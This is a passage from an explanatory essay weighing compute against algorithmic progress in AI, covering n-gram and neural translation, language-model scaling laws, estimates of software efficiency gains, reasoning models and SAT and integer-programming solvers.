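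They trained four learning methods on increasing amounts of this text and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of words and was still rising at a billion. Their results for two pairs show the size of the gain:

| Word pair | Errors with 1 million words | Errors with 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then, than | 3.8% | 1.2% |
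| among, between | 18.2% | 9.8% |

A thousandfold increase in text removed about two thirds of the errors for the first pair and nearly half for the second, "among" and "between". For the second pair, each tenfold increase therefore removed about a fifth of the remaining errors on average.

Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, compares five learning methods. The worst method trained on about 20 million words did better than the best trained on one million. At that level, switching from the worst method to the best helped no more than about a twentyfold increase in text. This is a large gain for software, but the new collection provided a thousandfold increase, and the web already held about 500 billion words.

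The best method also depended on the amount of text. One very simple program, which looked up the word that had appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words, was among the best with a million words of text but the worst with a billion. Letting several methods vote improved accuracy on small collections but reduced it on the largest. A researcher who tested only on a million words could therefore have chosen the wrong method for a billion.

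Most researchers tested on about a million words. Even at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora, the average amount of training text hardly changed between 1995 and 2000. This resembles Moravec's account of earlier AI, in which computers improved but the typical program did not get the extra power. Researchers' choice of graph may have contributed, because accuracy seemed to be levelling off by a million words on a linear scale but kept climbing on a logarithmic one.

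### Two trillion words and a crude rule

Machine translation used far more text. A statistical translation program looks for the English sentence e that best translates a foreign sentence f by maximising

P(e) · P(f | e).

The first factor, the language model, measures how likely the sentence is to occur in English. It needs only English text, which is plentiful, so it could use almost any amount of storage and processing. The second factor, the translation model, measures how well the two sentences correspond. It learns from the scarce documents that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings.

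*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed a chart ending with a translation system trained on well over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores. The system beat the previous best by a margin the audience had thought impossible. The usual measure of translation quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Each doubling of the training text raised the score by about the same amount.

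Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) built a language model from 975 billion words and punctuation marks and reported that using such large models improved translation by only 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points.

In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) used about two trillion words and punctuation marks to build models with up to 300 billion n-grams for Google's system. Two trillion is about eleven doublings of the billion words Banko and Brill had used six years earlier. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have supplied three of those doublings. The rest required many more machines and a company willing to pay for them.

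At this size, careful smoothing took a lot of computation. Kneser–Ney, the standard refined method, sets aside some probability for unseen sequences and divides it according to how many different words each candidate is known to follow. Brants and colleagues replaced it with a rule they called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing from the table, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) give 0.4 as a possible penalty.

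If "close the first" were missing as well as "please close the first", the program would fall back on "the first", which has an estimate of 0.86%, and apply the penalty twice. The score would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.86%, or about 0.14%. These scores are not probabilities, because they do not add up to 100% over all possible words, but a program can still use them to rank sentences.

As the training text grew, Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser–Ney. A larger text leaves fewer word sequences unseen, so the rule for estimating them matters less. Kneser–Ney was still clearly better at a billion words, with a perplexity of 67.6 against 87.9, but it took almost four times as much processor time. Stupid Backoff was a software advance suited to large machines, because it let Google use many more words, although it used each one less well.

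Large commercial systems, which had more machines, dominated the rankings for translation into English for several years, but in 2013 an academic group won convincingly with modest hardware. Saphra and colleagues credit KenLM, an efficient program for building and using n-gram models, for the win. A year later, Buck and colleagues applied Kneser–Ney smoothing to their 975 billion words, so better code and faster computers had by then made this refined method practical at about half of Google's 2007 scale.

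### The case for simple models

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three Google researchers, argued from this work in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that the size of a text collection can outweigh its faults. They compared the Brown Corpus, which contained a million words of English, with counts of sequences up to five words long that Google had released in 2006. The counts came from a trillion words of English on unfiltered web pages, which were full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences but provided a million times as much text.

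Halevy and colleagues doubted that language would ever have a theory as elegant as those of physics, noting that an informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. They advised researchers to "follow the data" by using methods that learn from plentiful unlabelled text, and by letting the model grow with the data instead of summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. In notes on their article, Marques summarises its main claim as simple models with a lot of data beating complex models with less.

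Banko and Brill's results support that claim, since their worst method performed best when it had twenty times as much text. But the simple model loses this advantage when all models have the same text. On a shared benchmark of about a billion words, Chelba reports a perplexity of 67.6 for a five-word model with Kneser–Ney smoothing and 51.3 for a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and carries information forward. A model that also counted sequences with gaps reached 52.9, so much of the improvement was possible without a neural network. Combining all the models reduced perplexity to 41.0, which suggests that they learned partly different things.

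Data quality mattered too. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words and let them label more text, keeping only the cases on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it reached 98.8%. Correct labels were free for this task but not for many others. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the grammatical category of every word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

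They also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, an informative word was present but had not occurred in the training text, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the nearby words that the program used were not enough to determine the answer, so more text would not have helped.

### What counting could not learn

A five-word model predicts each word from only the previous four. In "The dogs that chased the postman down the street were barking", it must choose between "was" and "were" based only on "postman down the street", which leaves out "dogs", the word that determines the verb form. Using longer sequences would not solve the problem, because each additional word multiplies the number of possible sequences by about 100,000.

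Rosenfeld (2000) had already reported an informal estimate from IBM suggesting that models of word pairs stopped improving after several hundred million words of text and that models of word triples would stop within a few billion. Google could benefit from much more text by using longer sequences, but these could not remove the limit permanently.

Counting also treats every word as an unrelated symbol. A model that has seen "close the window" thousands of times learns nothing about "close the shutters", even though the phrases are used in similar ways. Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* tested partial remedies such as clustering, which groups similar words so that they can share counts, and caching, which raises the probability of words that have appeared recently. These additions helped, but researchers had to design each one separately.

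Neural networks deal with both problems in one system. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for words used in similar ways, so examples of "window" also improve predictions about "shutters". A network that carries information from word to word, or accesses earlier words directly, can also use "dogs" to predict "were".

### How neural translation took over

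Translation researchers had tried neural networks by 2006, but only to replace the table of counts inside a statistical system. The larger change was to use one network for the entire translation. An encoder turns the original sentence into numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into a translation one word at a time. A technique called attention, added in 2014, lets the decoder give more weight to the relevant parts of the original sentence at each step.

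According to Saphra and colleagues, the encoder–decoder idea dates from 1997, and researchers revived it in 2013. A burst of work followed, and within about two years neural systems swept the annual translation competitions. Google announced Google Translate's switch to a neural system in 2016, and research on the statistical method quickly faded. The competition results don't show how much extra text the older systems would have needed to catch up. BLEU may have understated the gain, since it rewards matching phrases and so might favour systems that assemble translations from phrases.

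This was a bigger change than another doubling of text, and it came from a new method, as the 2010 claim would predict. But most new methods did not have this effect. Researchers had spent years adding grammar and meaning to statistical translation, often with good results on small datasets. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, but its statistical system still relied on a table of phrases when the company abandoned it.

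The successful method also needed new hardware. Saphra and colleagues attribute the revival of neural translation to GPUs. Even in 2018, training a leading system took several days on one machine. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches of examples made training nearly five times as fast on the same eight GPUs. The resulting system matched the first transformer's accuracy after less than five hours of training.

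An n-gram system would probably have gained much less from those GPUs, because it mostly looks up entries in an enormous table, while GPUs are best at arithmetic. Much of the improvement therefore depended on both the new method and the new machines, as with AlexNet. Sandberg's explanation for slow progress, that the necessary inventions are rare, fits only part of this history. Attention was new in 2014, but the basic design had been available for sixteen years before researchers had computers fast enough to make it competitive.

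## Language models

Modern language models are neural networks, nearly all of them Transformers. Like n-gram models, they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it.

The performance of language models improves regularly and predictably with compute, which is strong evidence that compute matters. The evidence that better hardware drove the gains is weaker, since most of the extra compute came from larger budgets and longer training runs. The contribution of better methods is still very uncertain.

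### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They scored each model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the usual measure for n-gram models.

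The loss followed a simple curve across eight orders of magnitude of compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant, and the formula assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth fortyfold raised the loss by only about 3%.

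Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict Kaplan and colleagues' own exponents, which imply that loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters. They favored larger models because these needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

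Developers largely followed this pattern, making models larger without training them on much more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute increases tenfold.

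Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. Developers make smaller adjustments to a network as training proceeds, and the best schedule for doing so depends on the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all runs, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and skewed the advice towards larger models. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

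DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is the scaling law that Ho and colleagues later adapted, with a floor, E, and separate terms for model size and text:

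L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the other two methods in the same paper also pointed to about 20. The corrected formula agrees with them:

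L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

It gives these losses for Gopher, for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

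Ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's total loss by less than 3%, but 1.817 of that loss cannot be removed by adding compute. The remaining part falls by a third. Halving that part takes about 49 times the compute with the corrected constants and about 88 times with the original ones, so the returns to very large increases in compute are very uncertain even under a well-studied law.

According to the same formula, a developer could have reached Gopher's loss with about 43% of Gopher's compute by changing only the model size and the amount of training data to match Chinchilla's better balance. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 2.3.

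Small changes in loss can correspond to large changes in exam results. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model scoring 50% would therefore reach 69%, and one scoring 90% would reach 95%.

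### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold since 2020. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations, nearly 900 times the compute of Gopher or Chinchilla.

In an analysis of what drove this growth, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of it to developers using more chips. Longer runs have supplied about a third since 2018, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. If both figures hold for the same models, faster chips account for the remainder:

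| Source of growth | Share, in logarithms | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 40% | 1.9 |
| Longer runs | 33% | 1.7 |
| Faster chips | 27% | 1.5 |
| Total | 100% | 5 |

The last share is a remainder, and it would be smaller after accounting for programs that keep chips busier, which may have added about 10% a year. If a faster chip also costs more, only part of its extra speed is hardware improvement in the strict sense. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases tenfold in about 17 months, which would take more than five years with faster chips alone.

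Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover both training and running models. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

This growth will be hard to sustain. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so leading developers have outpaced the supply partly by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production, and Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Training runs also cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget, and may overtake a rival who started much earlier. Epoch AI expects that growth from longer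 runs could end after 2027.

### Nine years of published models

The most cited estimate of how much better methods have contributed comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law that treats later models as if they were larger and trained on more text. They gathered results for more than 400 models on passages from Wikipedia and an older collection of text, and could use 231 of them. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

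Extending the average rate from their ten best formulas over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the compute used for training grew about a millionfold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023, with a ten-millionfold growth in compute. The later starting date fits better, because halving the compute needed for a given performance every 7.8 months takes about nine and a half years to produce that gain. With either starting date, growth in training compute accounts for about three fifths of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If faster chips provided 27% of the growth in training compute throughout, they account for only about a sixth of the growth in effective compute.

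Shapley attribution gives compute a larger part of the improvement in performance itself:

| From | To | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Better methods contributed less in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no sign that methods were improving more slowly, so they think the most likely reason is that budgets began to grow faster.

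No pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. The 22,000 figure comes from extending an average rate over nine years. Nobody has made the comparison it describes, between an early design trained with enormous compute and a recent design.

### When better laboratories choose different sizes

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how Ho and colleagues' assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods can distort their result. If the laboratories with the most text and compute also have the best methods, their models do better for both reasons. The formula ignores differences in methods between laboratories, so it attributes the whole advantage to text and compute. It then attributes too little of the improvement over time to better methods and underestimates how fast they progressed.

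The formula can also overestimate progress. A laboratory with excellent methods may choose a smaller training set because it doesn't need a huge one to beat its rivals, which leads the formula to underestimate the effect of text. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of text and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

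Whitfill's evidence for the second case is that estimates of the exponent β differ. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a first guess is that the rate is nine times too fast. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

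A correction that large is hard to justify, because the two exponents measure different things. The experiments separate out a floor, the loss that no model can avoid, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula does not. Leaving out the floor makes every exponent smaller, including the one for progress over time, so much of the effect cancels when one exponent is divided by the other. Kaplan and colleagues also held methods fixed but used no floor, and their exponent for text was 0.095. By that comparison, the overstatement would be a little over twofold, though the models and texts differ. Whitfill's general point still holds, because we can't tell from published results alone how laboratories chose their sizes.

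### Old and new networks retrained

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training the networks themselves. They first removed or replaced components of a small modern Transformer, one at a time. Changing how the size of adjustments varied during training made almost no difference, and better ways of recording word order helped a little. Improved optimisation and a technique that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range helped more, but each saved less than half the compute.

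Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave the 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Published estimates for methods they did not test give further factors of about 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined gain is about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

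Researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. To get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. A Transformer without later refinements improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements helped about the same amount at every size tested.

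The move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' is also scale-dependent. The two rules recommend similar models at the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but very different ones at large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3×10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical budget for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
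|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from many inventions came from these two, which became more valuable as the amount of computation grew. At 10^16 operations, the total gain would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years. Software would therefore have contributed far more than hardware at a large laboratory, but less than hardware at a small one.

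Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern. Three refinements that work at any model size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 in a model with 165 million parameters, while published work put the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 on large models. These results support the pattern only partly, because Josephson's team did not measure the Transformer's gain at several sizes.

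The main weakness is the extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations. If the Transformer's gain grows with an exponent 0.1 lower than the fitted one, the extrapolated figure is about three times too high. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two networks' exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but this does not test whether the trends stay straight at larger sizes.

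The extrapolation implies a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, which has some outside support. Ho and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 network at translation with 61 times less compute. No such check exists for the 352-fold gain in 2023, because nobody has trained an LSTM that large.

### One scale for many tests

Loss is a poor guide to what people can do with a model, and most tests become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. Their formula is

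score = σ(a·(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and a a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image recognition, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Tests with some of the same models link the scale together, much as shared opponents link chess ratings. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a rescaled version and has risen 14 points a year since the introduction of reasoning models.

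Ho, Denain and colleagues then estimated how capability rises with compute, using three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe, so they differ mainly in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The leading models improved by about 0.30 a year beyond the gains attributable to compute, which is equivalent to a sixfold yearly increase in compute.

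These figures give a rough split of recent progress between compute and better methods. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 a year (0.168 × ln 5), and better methods add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed rise of 0.55, and compute accounts for slightly less than half of it. If faster chips provide 27% of the growth in compute, they account for about an eighth of the growth in capability.

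The division of gains between compute and better methods depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the value of compute. Compute's share is about 55% with Llama 2 and about a third with Llama 3.1. Across the three families, the estimated gain from better methods ranges from nothing to 50-fold a year.

Anson Ho's 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI reviews these and other estimates. Their central values are mostly between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with error ranges that stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess is 10-fold a year, including improvements made after the main training run, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Some methods give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or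 about 244 million-fold.

In one of the review's clearer examples, GPT-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used the same amount of training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on MMLU. Based on the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models, the review estimates that the improvement was equivalent to increasing compute 2- to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over five years. Neither better chips nor bigger budgets for the final training run can explain the gap, since the two models used equal compute.

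### Better text and borrowed compute

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could improve efficiency tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs are still fairly similar. He suggests that scale-dependent improvements explain part of the gain and better training data much of the rest.

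Developers used to do little to select the web pages they trained language models on. They now filter the text, adjust the mix of subjects and add synthetic text, generated by other models, to teach particular skills. They also buy data from specialist companies, one of which, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Distillation is a related technique, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. This gain of more than thirtyfold excludes the compute that trained the larger model. As with the positions that Leela evaluated for Stockfish, an apparent improvement in software depends on earlier compute. If larger models wrote or selected part of the training text for gpt-oss-20b, its training compute was equal to GPT-3's only when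 the compute behind those larger models is left out.

Distillation can explain only part of the progress in language models. It reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but a developer who wants a model better than any existing one has no better model to imitate. Several studies in the review tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found rapid progress.

Direct comparisons of training text also show fairly modest gains. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large study in which most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although a tenfold gain has been claimed for a newer collection. The study covers general web text, so it provides little evidence about material written for particular skills. The evidence that better data matters therefore comes mainly from developers' spending and a few striking models, and no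 experiment has yet measured data's overall share of the gains.

### A developer's own techniques

Companies keep many of their methods secret, so one developer's improvements may not show up in an industry-wide trend. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate these improvements from the trend by dividing each model's MMLU-Pro score into the effects of its compute, release date and developer, and a remainder specific to that model. The models they studied came out between October 2022 and March 2025.

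Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold over that period, but the differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

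Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from compute used to train and run other models. Its Phi models are among the best-known examples of training on synthetic text, which other models generate, and Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used in a model's own training.

At the top of the range, they found that compute mattered most. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, which they divided as follows, in the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

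| Cause | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 |

The increase in compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. But this result depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4×10^27 operations, eight times as much as the largest run known to Epoch AI. If Grok 4's compute is used instead, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still by far the largest contribution. The increase is also measured from Llama 2, which was the best model in the sample but not in the world, since GPT-4 had come out in March 2023. Part of the increase in compute is therefore the gap between Meta's model and the leading models of the time.

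Efficiency mattered much more for models trained with less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the fall. Software therefore brings most of the gains for someone content with last year's abilities, but the best possible model depends mostly on compute.

### Where more compute did little

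Loss fell smoothly, but some skills improved slowly or not at all. Gopher used more than one and a half times GPT-3's compute and scored 16 points higher on MMLU, but it did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. With 64 sample questions in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly and Gopher 61.3%. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher but on more text, reached 72.3%. A model can learn only the facts in its training text, and Gopher, though larger than GPT-3, was trained on no more text.

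Better use of the same compute also brought a large gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Without sample questions, Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla 43.6%.

Neither more parameters nor a lower loss made models less likely to produce abusive text. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages each with Gopher and Chinchilla and found average toxicity scores of 0.081 and 0.087, a negligible difference. Earlier tests with Gopher had found that larger models were hardly better in this respect. A model trained to imitate web text also learns to imitate the abuse in it.

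GPT-4.5 is a more recent example of a large model with a modest performance gain. It scored 2.09 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.77 for the earlier GPT-4o. O1-mini, a small model that worked through problems step by step, scored 2.16.

### Reasoning models

O1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers teach them to do this after the main training run, largely by reinforcing their successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from this later training and from extra compute when the models are used. The gains have been especially large in mathematics, software engineering and science. Larger initial training runs also continue to help.

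Ho's review estimates that early reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the rate of progress at the frontier almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, a few months before reasoning models appeared. Their method detected changes that were not there in 38% of simulations on average, but every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

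A tenfold gain in training compute saves less than tenfold overall, because each answer takes more compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing an answer takes about two, so a model uses as much compute for answers as for training once it has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model like Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 billion answers of 500 tokens each. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens before each answer, the reasoning alone reaches that total after 420 million answers. A popular model can easily use more compute for reasoning than for training.

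Most estimates of software progress count only the compute used for initial training, so they attribute gains from later training and from compute used to generate answers to better software. Mertens and colleagues therefore left out ten reasoning models. When they included them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest cause. A fair comparison would give both models the same total compute, as in the trade-off Jones measured between training and play in Hex. Developers don't publish enough about the compute they use for later training or for generating answers to allow this comparison.

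The benefit of training models to reason probably also depends on scale. Ho suggests that it would have been a waste of time for GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, the gain also required larger training budgets, which the tenfold figure does not include.

Counting only operations may understate how much hardware contributes to the use of these models. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. The two figures differ because an agent's speed depends on more than arithmetic, such as how quickly a chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory.

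## Standard algorithms and solvers

Unlike translation, where the output can always be a little better, many standard problems in computer science, such as sorting a list, have exact answers. A new algorithm for such a problem is better mainly because it reaches the same answer with less work. This makes algorithms the easiest part of the field's output to compare with hardware, since progress in both can be measured as a speed-up. In most comparisons the two have contributed similar amounts, but the gains from algorithms vary enormously between problems.

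### Old solvers on new computers

A small example of the satisfiability problem (SAT) is the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Setting A and C to true and B to false makes all three bracketed clauses true. Three variables have only eight combinations of values, but 300 variables have about 10^90, too many for any computer to try.

Solvers of the early 1990s set one variable at a time, worked out what that implied, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. In the example, if A is true, the second clause forces C to be true, and the third then forces B to be false. In the late 1990s, solvers began to trace each contradiction to the choices that caused it and add a clause ruling out that combination, so that they didn't repeat it elsewhere in the search.

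In the swap test by Fichte and colleagues, the old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and the new one a 2.6 GHz Xeon. Each solver could use 512 MB of memory. Within the limit of 900 seconds each, the solvers finished the following numbers of the 200 problems:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
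| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers averaged 94 and 191. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Hardware accounts for 45% of the gain under Shapley attribution. If each generation gets credit for every problem that any of its solvers could finish, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old one each solved 124 problems.

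But about half of the improvement appears only when the new solvers run on the new computer. The new computer alone adds 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 41, while the two together add 138. A harder set of problems might have shown an even larger joint gain, since the new solvers on the new computer solved almost all of the problems in this one.

Some of the joint gain probably comes from tuning solvers to modern hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver competition but was the weakest of the three new solvers on the old computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its design suits modern hardware. Two solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth allow a cleaner comparison, because he wrote both in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks. His clause-learning solver went from 31 problems on the old computer to 98 on the new one. His other solver, an older kind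 that only backtracks, went from 6 to 4. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, the backtracking solver went from 4 to 45. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore did almost nothing for the oldest method without better software.

### Planning with whole numbers

A linear program is a planning problem in which the costs and limits are all simple sums. For example, a factory might want the most profitable mix of products given its labour and materials. According to *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017), the first linear program solved, in 1947, had 77 variables and took 120 person-days by hand.

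Mixed-integer programming adds the condition that some quantities must be whole numbers. For example, an airline cannot send 3.5 aircraft to Berlin. A solver ignores this condition at first. If the best plan uses 3.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most three aircraft and another with at least four, and repeats this for other fractions. The result is a tree of linear programs. The solver can drop any branch whose best fractional plan is worse than a whole-number plan it has already found. It also adds constraints that exclude fractional plans without losing any whole-number ones. These techniques shrink the tree, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess.

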